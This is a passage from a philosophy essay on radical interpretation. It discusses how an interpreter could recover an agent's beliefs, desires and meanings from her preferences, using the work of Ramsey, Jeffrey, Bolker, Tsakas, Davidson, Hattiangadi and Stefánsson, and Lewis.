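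These lotteries closely resemble Ramsey's coin gamble, and nobody can offer them either. Baccelli adds that to compare a lottery on which his wife probably lives with one on which she probably dies, Mr Smith has to rank acting on one opinion above acting on a conflicting one, and no choice he could face has that form. Baccelli still accepts the method, and concludes that an interpreter can identify beliefs only by counting preferences that go beyond choices. Even then, the interpreter can find out that the devastated husband ignores bets on his wife's death because he would not care about the money, and not because he thinks her death impossible, but cannot find out how likely he thinks it is.

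Drèze proposed using events that the agent can influence. His example is an archer betting on his own shots. The archer may miss on purpose if a miss pays well enough, and how hard he tries at different stakes is evidence of what he wants. But Mr Smith cannot affect the outcome of the operation if he is not the one performing it, and Tsakas notes that the approach also fails for anything that has already happened.

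Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses stochastic choice, a record of how often an agent picks each option when the same kind of choice comes up many times. He proves that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities by comparing the agent's choices under two amounts of information, one strictly more informative than the other. A loan officer's decisions give a rough example. Before she reads an applicant's file, she puts the probability that he will repay at 0.5. Half the files are strong and raise this to 0.8, and half are weak and lower it to 0.2. A rival interpretation halves her odds on repayment throughout and doubles what is at stake for her if he repays. Her probability is then one third before reading the file, two thirds after a strong one and one ninth after a weak one.

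The rival fits what she does with each file, just as A and B gave the same predictions when the sky brightened. But if she learns by the rules of probability, her opinions after reading, averaged over the files she expects to see, must equal her opinion before reading. On the original interpretation, the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, which matches her earlier opinion. On the rival, the average of two thirds and one ninth is about 0.39, but her earlier opinion was 0.33. The interpreter can therefore reject the rival if he has many independent cases and assumes that strong files arrive as often as she expects. Tsakas points out that no such record can exist for a single event, such as one election or one patient's recovery.

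Tsakas proposes a method for single events in a paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2025. He imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She would enjoy money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery mislead in the same way as Mr Smith's. Suppose her husband is unknowingly in a trial of a new drug, and she learns that he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She cares a great deal whether he recovers or stays paralysed, but in either case she doesn't care which of the two he took. Tsakas calls the treatment he took, drug or placebo, a proxy.

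The interpreter offers her bets on the drug that he calls off unless the husband recovers. Whatever a dollar is worth to her if he recovers, it is worth the same on both sides of such a bet, so the bets reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug if he recovers. Suppose the answer is 0.75. Bets that he calls off unless the husband stays paralysed give, say, one third. If *r* is her degree of belief in recovery, her overall degree of belief that he took the drug is

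0.75 × *r* + ⅓ × (1 − *r*).

She has heard that this is 0.5, so *r* must be 0.4. Her belief that he recovers if he took the placebo, which is what she would have thought if there had been no trial, is (0.25 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2.

The interpreter can use the recipe to check whether the rival interpretations are still plausible. If he doubles the agent's odds on the patient's recovery and halves what money is worth to her if the patient recovers, *r* becomes four sevenths. But she would then have to be about 57% confident that the patient took the drug, when she has heard that the chances were even.

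Tsakas replaces the false assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers with the assumption that she doesn't care about the drug once the outcome is settled. The new assumption is plausible unless the drug has side effects. Ramsey needed a proposition whose truth made no difference to the agent at all, whereas Tsakas needs only one that makes no difference given the outcome, which is much easier to find. The drug must also make some difference to her belief in recovery, since otherwise the two values, here 0.75 and one third, would be equal and the equation would not determine *r*. The method might also correct real measurements. Psychologists report that people overestimate the chances of political outcomes they favour, and Tsakas notes that part of this effect may come from the false assumption that people value the stakes equally whoever wins.

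### Jeffrey's theory and its rivals

Savage's problems come from dividing the world into states, which the agent has beliefs about, and consequences, which she wants. Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, as Samet and Schmeidler put it, there are no consequences and therefore no acts. An agent assigns each proposition both a degree of belief and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news that it is true would be. She can believe to some degree that tomorrow will be sunny and also want it to be. In place of Savage's acts, Jeffrey uses propositions that the agent can make true.

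Write *P* for probability and des for desirability. When two propositions *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

des(*X* or *Y*) = (*P*(*X*) × des(*X*) + *P*(*Y*) × des(*Y*)) / (*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)).

News that is already certain, such as that it will either rain or not, gets a desirability of 0. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for the theory in 1966. If an agent's preferences among propositions satisfy certain axioms, there are a *P* and a des that obey this rule and rank the propositions as she does. One axiom requires "*X* or *Y*" to rank between *X* and *Y* if she prefers one to the other. The theorem also requires that she can divide any proposition into ever more specific ones.

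The theorem does not make *P* unique. Given one pair *P* and des that fits her preferences, an interpreter can choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and define

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*)

des′(*X*) = (*a* × des(*X*) + *b*) / (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*).

The new pair fits equally well under three conditions: *ad* − *bc* must be positive, *c* × des(*X*) + *d* must be positive for every proposition *X* that she gives a probability above 0, and *P*′ must assign probability 1 to any certainty. Because a certainty has desirability 0, the last condition means that *d* = 1. For its new desirability to be 0 too, *b* must be 0.

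Under the averaging rule, the product *P*(*X*) × des(*X*) is additive over mutually exclusive propositions, just as probability is. *P*′ is *c* times this product plus *d* times *P*, so it is additive too, as a probability must be. The product of *P*′ and des′ is *a* × *P*(*X*) × des(*X*) + *b* × *P*(*X*), which is also additive, so the new pair satisfies the averaging rule. When *ad* − *bc* is positive, des′ rises whenever des does, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

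### A case with three possibilities

Suppose a woman has applied for a job. She may get it (*A*), someone else may get it (*B*), or the firm may cancel the post (*C*). On the first interpretation, her degrees of belief in *A*, *B* and *C* are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and their desirabilities are 2, −1 and 0. With *a* = *d* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.4, her degree of belief in *A* on the rival interpretation is 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, and the desirability of *A* is 2/1.8, or about 1.11. To check the rival, the interpreter has to go through every proposition that can be formed from the three possibilities.

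| Proposition | *P* | des | *P*′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| *A* or *C* | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| *C* | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *A* or *B* | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| *A* or *B* or *C* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* or *C* | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.55 | −0.91 |
| *B* | 0.50 | −1 | 0.30 | −1.67 |

Both desirability columns fall from top to bottom, with the same three propositions tied in the middle, so the two interpretations give her the same preferences. They differ in her opinions and in how strong her desires are. On the first interpretation, she thinks someone else is twice as likely to get the job as she is, and she wants the job more than she dreads losing it to someone else. On the rival, she thinks she is more likely to get the job than someone else is, and she dreads losing it more than she wants it.

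Other values of *c* give other rival interpretations. The second condition allows any *c* between −0.5 and 1, so her belief that she will get the job, 0.25 + 0.5*c*, can be anything between 0 and 0.75. She thinks she is more likely than someone else to get the job if *c* is above 0.25, and less likely if it is below. A change of units, to which Davidson compared the leftover freedom in interpretation, never reverses an order in this way.

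Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, hold that an interpreter who relies on Jeffrey's theory cannot tell which of almost any two logically independent propositions an agent believes more strongly, provided she neither nearly rules them out nor finds them nearly neutral. This claim is too strong, because the recipe for constructing a rival interpretation multiplies a proposition's probability by a factor that depends only on its desirability. If two propositions are equally desirable, the more probable one is therefore more probable on every rival. In their own example, Karla considers whether it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or whether it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. If she doesn't care about snow, the two are equally desirable, so the order of their probabilities is fixed.

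The interpreter can even discover this order from her preferences by combining each of the two propositions with a less welcome possibility *Z* that excludes them both. Suppose the London and Copenhagen propositions have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 and a desirability of 1 each, and *Z* has probability 0.1 and desirability −1. Then "London or *Z*" has a desirability of 0.33 and "Copenhagen or *Z*" has 0.5. She prefers the second because the more probable proposition outweighs *Z* by more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's conclusion does hold when the two propositions differ enough in desirability, as *A* and *B* do in the job case.

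### What it costs to remove the rivals

If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the agent, *c* would have to be 0, making *P*′ equal to *P*. A positive *c* would make *c* × des(*X*) + 1 negative for something bad enough, and a negative *c* would do the same for something good enough. Desirability has to be unbounded in both directions, because if only the good things were unlimited, small positive values of *c* would still be possible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unbounded, and find it hard to see why having beliefs at all would require unbounded desires. Unbounded utilities also lead to the St Petersburg paradox, where a gamble whose prizes keep doubling in utility as their chances halve has infinite expected utility, so an agent should give up any finite prize to play it. The philosopher James Joyce takes this to show that unbounded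 preferences are irrational.

Joyce's remedy is to add a second ranking, which compares how confident the agent is in different propositions. An interpreter doesn't have to derive this ranking from her preferences. In the job case a single comparison would be enough. If the woman is as confident that someone else will get the job as that no one else will, her belief in *B* is 0.5, and only *c* = 0 gives that value. But the interpreter needs some way to find out how confident she is. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that "raw behaviour", Lewis's phrase for his interpreter's starting point, does not reveal this, and Joyce does not try to reduce belief to preference.

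Bradley showed in 1998 that the rivals disappear if the agent also has preferences about which of two conditionals to learn is true. Assume that learning a conditional makes no difference to her when its condition is false, and does not change how likely she thinks the condition is. The desirability of "if *X*, then *Y*" is then *P*(*X*) × (des(*X* and *Y*) − des(*X*)). Suppose that on the first interpretation, the job applicant gives a desirability of 3 to getting the job with a private office, and −0.5 to losing it to someone else and hearing why. The news "if I get the job, I will have an office" is then worth 0.25 × (3 − 2) = 0.25 to her, and the news "if someone else gets it, the firm will tell me why" is worth 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25, so she is indifferent. On the rival with *c* = 0.4, the first is worth 0.11 and the second 0.31, so she prefers the second. An interpreter who knew whether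 she was indifferent could reject one of the two interpretations.

According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, no choice could reveal a preference between two conditionals, such as "if I have chicken, I have white wine" and "if I have beef, I have beer". We can watch someone choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not between the conditionals themselves. That may be too strict. A diner who does not know what the kitchen will send could choose between ordering white wine if it sends chicken and ordering beer if it sends beef. But these orders would be gambles much like Ramsey's, and the interpreter would have to assume that placing an order does not change her opinion about what the kitchen will send.

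The interpreter might also return to Savage's stronger axioms, which do single out one set of probabilities if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object to Savage's use of constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018) showed that two such acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even two are too many. If Karla thinks that a meteorite might kill everyone, she must have a preference about some act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

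### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson arrange these results as a trilemma for anyone who hopes to use a representation theorem to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about her. The first horn is underdetermination, where the theorem leaves several sets of probabilities that disagree even about which propositions are more likely, as in Jeffrey's theory. The second is inapplicability, where the axioms are so strong that no actual person comes close to satisfying them. Savage's constant acts are an example, and unbounded desires seem to be another. The third is inaccessibility, where the theorem relies on a fact about the agent's mind that cannot be learned from her behaviour, such as Joyce's ranking of confidence or Bradley's preferences between conditionals. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people actually choose, would not help,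 because it gives "decision weights" to chances, and an agent's preferences do not show which degrees of belief lie behind the weights.

The difficulty comes from using one set of axioms for two jobs. The axioms must be weak enough for every ordinary believer to satisfy, if having beliefs and desires depends on satisfying them, but strong enough to exclude all but one interpretation, if they are also to tell the interpreter what an agent believes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect a theorem that does both, though they do not claim to have proved that none could. This is a serious problem for Davidson and Lewis, who both relied on Bolker's theorem, although Lewis thought that if many interpretations fit, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

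The argument also works only if there is a fact about which proposition Karla believes more strongly. Someone who thinks that her attitudes consist only of her preferences would call this indeterminate. On that view, there is no fact about whether the job applicant expects to get the job, which is hard to accept because she could simply tell us.

Recent work in economics does better than the trilemma might suggest, because economists don't have to start from the physical facts. Lu can assume that the loan officer learns as probability theory requires, and Tsakas can assume that the wife doesn't care about the drug once she knows the outcome. These are assumptions about the agent's mind, but they are modest and common sense usually supports them. Tsakas must also assume that the wife understands and believes the statement "he had an even chance of getting the drug".

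## Using what the agent says

The job applicant could tell us whether she expects to get the job. If she says "Someone else will probably get it", her remark counts against the rival interpretation, on which she thinks she is the likelier candidate, only if she uses "probably" in its usual sense. A stubborn defender of the rival interpretation can reply that she uses the word for things she thinks unlikely, in which case her remark fits that interpretation too.

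Davidson argued in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) and later essays that whenever a speaker holds a sentence true, she does so because of what she takes it to mean and what she believes. Suppose a woman looks up at a clear sky and sincerely says, "It is raining". An interpreter could explain this by ascribing to her an odd belief about the weather or an odd meaning for "raining", and the less he relies on one, the more he must rely on the other. He therefore cannot find her meanings first and then use them to work out her beliefs. Desire is a third unknown, because whether a speaker is sincere depends on what she wants.

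Davidson inherited the problem from Quine. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Quine's best-known example, a rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and a linguist who knows nothing of his language writes down "Lo, a rabbit". A second linguist, who suspects that the man believes in parts but not in whole objects, writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". An undetached part of a rabbit is in view whenever a rabbit is, so the man will say yes and no to "Gavagai?" on exactly the occasions that both linguists expect.

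Quine's linguist is compiling a translation manual. Davidson's interpreter also starts from nothing, but wants to know what the speaker means, believes and desires. Davidson called this task radical interpretation. For the speaker's meaning, Davidson wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of her sentences is true. If she speaks Bosnian, the theory might imply that "Kafa je gotova" is true when she says it if and only if the coffee is ready. Since there is no limit to the sentences she could produce, the theory has to derive these conditions from a finite vocabulary, as the Polish logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to do for formal languages.

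### Why Davidson began with preferences between sentences

Davidson at first hoped to work out what a speaker's sentences mean from which ones she holds true and what causes her to hold them true. He later came to think this was not enough. Suppose an interpreter guesses that one of her sentences means there is a patter on the roof and another means it is raining. If he is right, becoming confident of the first should make her more confident of the second. Words for things nobody can directly observe get much of their meaning from such links, and the interpreter needs her degrees of belief to trace them.

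No one can observe degrees of belief, but decision theory can derive them from preferences. However, it takes meaning for granted, because an experimenter describes the options in words and assumes that the subject understands them as he does. According to Davidson's *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, experiments had repeatedly called this assumption into question. Decision theory and a theory of meaning each need something that only the other can provide, so Davidson wanted to build both at once, from evidence that an interpreter could collect without already knowing the agent's beliefs, desires or meanings. He developed the plan further in *A New Basis for Decision Theory* (1985) and in lectures published in 1990.

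Davidson took as his evidence the agent's preference that one sentence rather than another be true. An interpreter might know that the agent would rather one string of sounds be true than another without knowing what either means.

Ramsey's gambles could not serve as the starting point. "A piano if it rains, a pencil if it stays dry" describes a link, presumably a causal one, between an event and a prize, and an interpreter must understand much of the agent's language before he can tell that a sentence describes such a link. Ramsey's method also requires that the agent not care about the event itself, and that the thought of the prize not influence how likely she thinks the event is. An experimenter can choose situations where these conditions probably hold, but someone interpreting everything a person says cannot.

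Jeffrey's theory avoids gambles because any proposition that could come true in several ways already carries a risk. Suppose a card player expects to win five dollars if the next card is a club and nothing otherwise. How much she wants "The player bets a dollar" to be true is an average of how much she wants each way it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The average can also reflect any liking she has for clubs themselves, or a belief that she has some chance of winning without one. Jeffrey's method for finding beliefs and desires depends only on how propositions combine through "and", "or" and "not". An interpreter who could find the words for these in the agent's language could therefore apply the method to her sentences, in place of propositions, before knowing what they mean.

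### Finding "not both"

One connective is enough to define all the other truth-functional connectives. If *p*|*q* means "not both *p* and *q*", then *p*|*p* is equivalent to "not *p*", and the denial of *p*|*q* is equivalent to "*p* and *q*".

Davidson needed three attempts to find a test for such a connective, as Rabinowicz (2002) recounts in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. In 1978 he proposed to look for "neither … nor", using the principle that someone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers "not *q*" to "not *p*". In Jeffrey's theory this holds generally only if *p* and *q* are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning one would not change her confidence in the other. "Not both" would also pass this test.

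In 1979 he tried "either … or … but not both", assuming that the compound sentence always ranks between the two sentences it joins. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that it does not. Take three equally likely possibilities, *C*, *D* and *E*, with desirabilities of 0, 2 and 3. "*C* or *D*" has a desirability of 1 and "*C* or *E*" has 1.5. Exactly one of these two sentences is true when *D* or *E* is the case, so the compound has a desirability of 2.5, higher than either.

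In 1980 Davidson chose "not both" as the connective to identify in the agent's speech. His test uses the fact that a sentence that cannot be false has a desirability of 0. The desirabilities of any sentence and its denial, weighted by their probabilities, must also average 0, so they cannot both be above 0 or both below it.

If "|" means "not both", then *q*|(*q*|*q*) means "not both *q* and not *q*", which cannot be false. So the interpreter looks for a connective that meets these conditions for every *p* and *q*:

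- if she prefers *p* to *q*|(*q*|*q*), she likes *p*|*p* no better than *q*|(*q*|*q*);
- if she prefers *q*|(*q*|*q*) to *p*, she likes *p*|*p* at least as much as *q*|(*q*|*q*).

Davidson later added that for some *p* and *q* the agent must not be indifferent between *p*|*p* and *q*|*q*. Otherwise a connective that always produced a true sentence would pass the test.

Rabinowicz found that "neither … nor" still passes the test for "not both". On that reading *q*|(*q*|*q*) is a contradiction, which has no desirability in Jeffrey's theory, so the agent never ranks it and the two conditions never apply. Requiring that she like some sentence at least as much as *q*|(*q*|*q*) rules out this reading. Even then, "it is impossible that both" and "it is improbable that both" might pass. Rabinowicz therefore proposes trial and error, in which the interpreter assumes that he has found "not both" and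 then checks whether all her preferences obey Jeffrey's axioms. If they do not, he has probably chosen the wrong connective, or she does not rank sentences by expected utility.

The interpreter would have an easier time if he also knew which sentences she holds true and false, since she should hold *p*|*q* false exactly when she holds both *p* and *q* true. Rabinowicz wonders why Davidson gave up this evidence, since an interpreter can describe it, too, without knowing what the sentences mean. He suggests that Davidson may have liked the elegance of using only one kind of evidence, or that Jeffrey had made him suspicious of yes-or-no belief.

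### From preferences to meanings

The interpreter can now apply Jeffrey's theory. Because a sentence and its denial average out at 0, her degree of belief in a sentence *s* is

*P*(*s*) = des(not *s*) / (des(not *s*) − des(*s*)).

In the earlier table for the job applicant, getting the job has a desirability of 2 and not getting it has a desirability of −0.67, so her probability of getting it is −0.67 / (−0.67 − 2), or 0.25. But her preferences do not fix these desirabilities, and the rival figures give a probability of 0.45. Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory left this freedom and welcomed it, because he expected the same sort of freedom in interpreting speech.

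So far the interpreter understands only her connectives. In Davidson's account, he next looks for the rest of her logical vocabulary. Someone who is sure of "*a* is *b*" and "*a* is *F*" will generally be sure of "*b* is *F*", whatever *F* means, so an expression that fits this pattern as the first "is" does probably expresses identity. Then he observes how her degrees of belief change with her surroundings. If she is confident of "Kafa je gotova" when the coffee is ready and doubts it when it is not, he can provisionally take it to mean that the coffee is ready. He interprets the more theoretical words last, by what she treats as evidence for sentences containing them.

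All this relies on the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should prefer interpretations on which the agent is largely right or reasonable. Quine took the name from the philosopher N. L. Wilson. Rawling calls it a deliberate misnomer, since following the rule isn't generous if one must follow it to interpret at all. Quine's linguist could set charity aside if that made the translation strikingly simpler. Davidson thought that an interpreter who found large and obvious failures of reason in a speaker no longer had grounds for ascribing beliefs to her.

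Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, separates Davidson's principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find a good deal of logical order in the agent's beliefs, and to find that she acts on her desires in light of those beliefs. Someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor, for example, must also think that he is a man and unmarried. Correspondence requires the interpreter to assume that she responds to the same features of the world as he would in her place, so that most of her beliefs about her surroundings come out true. Davidson gave agreement about what anyone can openly see priority over agreement about what is hidden or inferred, and agreement about general laws priority over agreement about particular cases. He also applied charity to desires. The interpreter must find that the agent shares many of his basic values, although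 Davidson expected much more disagreement over matters such as justice and social welfare.

The principle of charity rules out the most extravagant rival interpretations. If the umbrella agent meant "dry" by "raining", she would be wrong about the weather nearly every day. The defender who reinterprets "probably" must also do so when the applicant talks about dice, buses and tomorrow's dinner, which implies that she constantly expects the wrong things. The funnel interpretation attributes a strange desire and a false belief to the agent. But choosing the interpretation that makes her beliefs as true as possible doesn't separate A from B, because a degree of belief of 0.4 in rain is no more true than one of 0.2.

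### Problems with the evidence and the theorem

Davidson wanted his procedure to show that an interpreter could in principle work out all three unknowns together, not to describe how people understand one another in ordinary life. The procedure is therefore open to objection if its evidence already presupposes one of the unknowns, but not because it would take forever to carry out.

Suppose an interpreter shows Karla two sentences and she picks one. She may have picked it because she wants it to be true or because she believes that it is, and the interpreter needs a way to tell which. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise this problem in a footnote to *Radical interpretation and decision theory* and set it aside, but it is serious. Her choice expresses the preference that Davidson needs only if she takes it as a way of making the sentence true, or at least of saying which one she would like to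 be true. The interpreter cannot explain this to her without a shared language. He could try to teach her by making whatever she picks come true, but then he would need to know what the sentence means. Davidson rejected gambles because an interpreter has to understand the agent's language before he can offer them, and it is not clear that choices between sentences avoid this problem.

Jeffrey's theory also needs more propositions than any language has sentences. Bolker's theorem assumes that propositions can be divided without end, and that for any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, there is a proposition exactly as strong as all of them together. The sentences of a language cannot meet both requirements. Suppose a collection contains, for each simple sentence in the language, either that sentence or its denial, so that it settles every question the language can raise. If a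 single sentence were as strong as the whole collection, it could not be divided further, which breaks the first requirement. If there is no such sentence, the second fails. Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project cannot work as it stands.

An approximate result might be enough. In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* (1996), Davidson allowed some "fitting and fudging" when an interpreter looks for the pattern of rational choice in what people do. But someone would have to prove that the theorem still holds approximately for a language with enough sentences. Rabinowicz points out that this would not be easy and that Davidson never took it up. Davidson's earlier finite theory with Suppes would not help, because it relied on the ethically neutral propositions he was now trying to avoid.

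### When the rivals disagree about what she holds true

Even if the theorem applied perfectly, several probability functions would fit the agent's preferences, and some would differ on which sentences she holds true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe two sentences with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on one function and 0.4 and 0.6 on another. If holding a sentence true means believing it to a degree above about 0.5, she holds only the first sentence true on the first function and only the second sentence true on the other.

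The recipe from the previous section produces this swap. Suppose the firm will certainly appoint either the applicant or one other candidate. On the first interpretation, "The other candidate will get it" has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, while "I will get it" has a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5. Setting *c* to one third gives the other candidate's success a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of −1.5, and gives her own a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 1. On this second interpretation she expects to win rather than lose, but her preferences are the same, provided she doesn't take seriously any possibility with a desirability of −3 or lower.

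Under the principle of charity, an interpreter looks for meanings that make the sentences she holds true come out true. If the other candidate gets the job, an interpreter who starts from the first function will look for a meaning that makes "The other candidate will get it" true, while one who starts from the second will look for a meaning that makes "I will get it" true. Because the interpreter could start from either function, meaning is not fixed either, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that it is underdetermined which interpretation is the most charitable. They add that there may be no fixed threshold for holding a sentence true. People will not usually say that their lottery ticket will lose, however sure they are, but they will say that they are not going to buy a holiday home in the Bahamas next year.

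The effect on meaning is smaller than the example suggests, because the recipe barely changes the probabilities of the sentences that an interpreter relies on first. Someone standing in a downpour is almost certain that it is raining. Hearing so would tell her almost nothing new, so the sentence's desirability is normally close to 0 and every rival function gives it nearly the same probability. An interpreter can therefore work out "raining", "coffee" and many other everyday words whichever function he uses, and then apply them to sentences she is less sure about. He will find theoretical words harder, because he has to rely on what counts as evidence for what, and the rival functions differ on that. Rabinowicz reports Isaac Levi's proof that if two sentences are independent on one function that fits her preferences, they are not independent on infinitely many others that also fit.

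Levi suggested that charity might reduce the number of rivals. Rabinowicz doubts that it can help so early, since in Davidson's plan charity comes in only after the interpreter has the probabilities. But an interpreter could keep all the functions that fit, work out the everyday words, and then favour the function that makes the agent's expectations most accurate over many cases. This would often be sensible, but it would build in a particular error. A positive *c* raises the probability of everything she would welcome and lowers that of everything she dreads, so she is more hopeful on some rivals than on others. If she really is overoptimistic, an interpreter who insists on accuracy will mistake her hopefulness for eagerness, and will assign her a lower expectation of getting the job, and a stronger desire for it, than she has.

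### Fahrenheit and Centigrade

Davidson compared the remaining interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Centigrade, as well as to weights in grams and ounces. The numbers differ, but neither scale is mistaken. On this view, an interpreter uses his own sentences to keep track of someone's beliefs, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperature, and more than one system works.

The comparison works when something about the agent stays the same under every interpretation and a rule converts one interpretation into another, as with a change in the unit of utility. Translating the man's word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit-part" comes close to this, if the second linguist also adjusts his translations of words such as "same" and "another" to match. The linguists then agree on when the man's whole sentences are true, but credit him with different views about what rabbits are.

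A rule converts one interpretation of the job applicant into the other without changing her preferences. But the rule can reverse which of two things she thinks is more likely, whereas converting Fahrenheit to Centigrade never changes which of two rooms is warmer. The comparison with temperature scales therefore holds for the order of her desires but not for her beliefs.

Rawling takes the objection further. Different length scales assign different numbers to the same objects, but he thinks interpretations need not even agree on which beliefs and desires there are to measure. One interpreter may take a hand movement for a signal and explain it by a set of beliefs and intentions, while another may take it for a scratch and ascribe none of them. Rawling concludes that interpretations have to agree only on how the agent is disposed to move in given circumstances. If, as Davidson held, there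 is nothing more to her beliefs than an interpreter could discover, it seems to follow that she has no beliefs. Yet charity requires the interpreter to assume that she has many beliefs, most of them true.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, since all the acceptable interpretations may still agree on some facts. They may all attribute to the umbrella agent the belief that it is raining when she is standing in the rain, and to the applicant the desire to get the job. Davidson could count these as facts about their minds and deny that there are any others, but then there would be no fact about what the applicant expects to happen.

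## Fitting the agent's whole history of evidence and action

Davidson's interpreter starts from a speaker's attitudes to her own sentences. David Lewis thought that this kind of method treats language too much as a display of belief, and pays too little attention to language as a social practice and to the beliefs people show in what they do without speaking. The interpreter of Karl that Elliott uses comes from Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). She knows every physical fact about Karl, including what light and sound reach him and how one physical event in him depends on another. She can therefore tell what would have happened to him in other circumstances, but she knows nothing about what he believes, wants or means.

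Lewis used the interpreter, who knows more than anyone could, to ask how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones. He did not intend a practical method. He assumed that two people who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant.

### The six principles

Lewis took the conditions from common sense, which he regarded as a rough theory of how people's beliefs and desires normally relate to what they perceive and do. Anything that counts as Karl's beliefs and desires must more or less conform to that theory. Lewis listed six principles, but warned that some might be redundant and others might be missing.

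Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to. She has to judge this by her own opinions, and Lewis suggested that it would be no better to go by opinions she does not hold. But she must allow for the life Karl has led. Lewis proposed that a single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. If Karl's evidence has misled him, the interpreter should ascribe to him the mistakes she would have made in his place. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects people, for example in whether they learn to like raw eel.

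Rationalisation connects Karl's beliefs and desires to his behaviour, by which Lewis meant bodily movement described in physical terms. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path is behaviour in this sense, but his signing a cheque is not, because signing involves an intention. Given the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to him, the way he moves at a given moment should have at least as high an expected utility as any other way he might move.

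The other four principles concern language. Under truthfulness, a word's meaning depends partly on what speakers want and expect when they use it. "Ionlay!" can mean that a lion is present only if Karl wants to say it only when there is a lion, and believes there is one when he hears others say it. He must also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way. Under generativity, a finite set of fairly simple rules must yield the meanings of all his sentences. Under the manifestation principle, the sentences Karl could be brought to utter should normally express things he strongly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. The triangle principle requires that he believe something to the same degree whether we state it in his language or in ours.

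Lewis preferred to apply these principles in almost the opposite order to Davidson. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from charity and rationalisation, treating his speech as just another bodily movement. Given those beliefs and desires, she then looks for meanings that satisfy truthfulness and that simple rules can generate. Finally, she uses the triangle principle to work out how Karl would express his beliefs in his own language. The manifestation principle should then hold automatically.

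As Lewis reconstructed Davidson's order, the interpreter starts from the sentences Karl is disposed to utter, works out his beliefs and meanings together, and only then uses rationalisation to find his desires. Lewis objected that this order leaves out truthfulness and gives behaviour other than speech no role in settling what Karl believes. Suppose the job applicant says that someone else will probably get the job, and then rents a flat beside the firm's office. Renting the flat is evidence of what she expects as well as what she wants, and Lewis's order lets the interpreter use it as both. But the rest of his order depends on the first step, in which the interpreter has to find beliefs and desires together without any help from words.

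### A test that covers every possible history

Lewis (1974) stated rationalisation as a condition on what Karl actually does, but much of what makes a state a particular belief or desire may never show in his actions. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) gives the example that Karl may fear clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from them, even if he never meets one. Elliott complains that readers of the 1974 paper often treat charity as a test of Karl's beliefs against his actual evidence and rationalisation as a separate test against his actual behaviour, and then look for a compromise. An interpreter who did this would ignore how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different.

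In his later work, Lewis required the interpretation to make sense of both what a person does and what they would have done after any other course of experience. Suppose the umbrella agent sees a dark sky and takes her umbrella. She may want to stay dry or simply like how she looks with it, and either desire gives her a good reason to take it. If the sky had been clear, she would have left it behind in the first case and taken it in the second. Lewis's requirement can therefore rule out one interpretation even if the sky is dark every day of her life.

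Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, stated the test exactly for a simplified agent. An interpretation gives a probability and a utility to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could be. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief before she has any evidence. When evidence arrives, she conditionalises, setting the probability of every world it rules out to 0 and raising the others in proportion until they add up to 1. The utilities stay the same. The interpretation fits if, after every course of evidence she could receive, she would act in a way that has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative.

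The test connects moments that the simpler principles treat separately. If Karl's beliefs this afternoon result from his beliefs this morning and what he heard at lunch, then what he would have done after hearing something else is also evidence about his beliefs this morning, and so about his beliefs this afternoon.

Fitting the whole history also helps rule out an interpretation that rationalisation alone could never exclude. On this interpretation, as Elliott describes it, Karl is a fatalist who is always certain that the only thing he can do is what he actually does. If he has only one option, it automatically has the highest expected utility. Elliott replies that nobody who started with reasonable opinions and learned from an ordinary life would come to believe this. The reply depends on a limit on which opinions Karl can start with, as well as a test of how he revises them.

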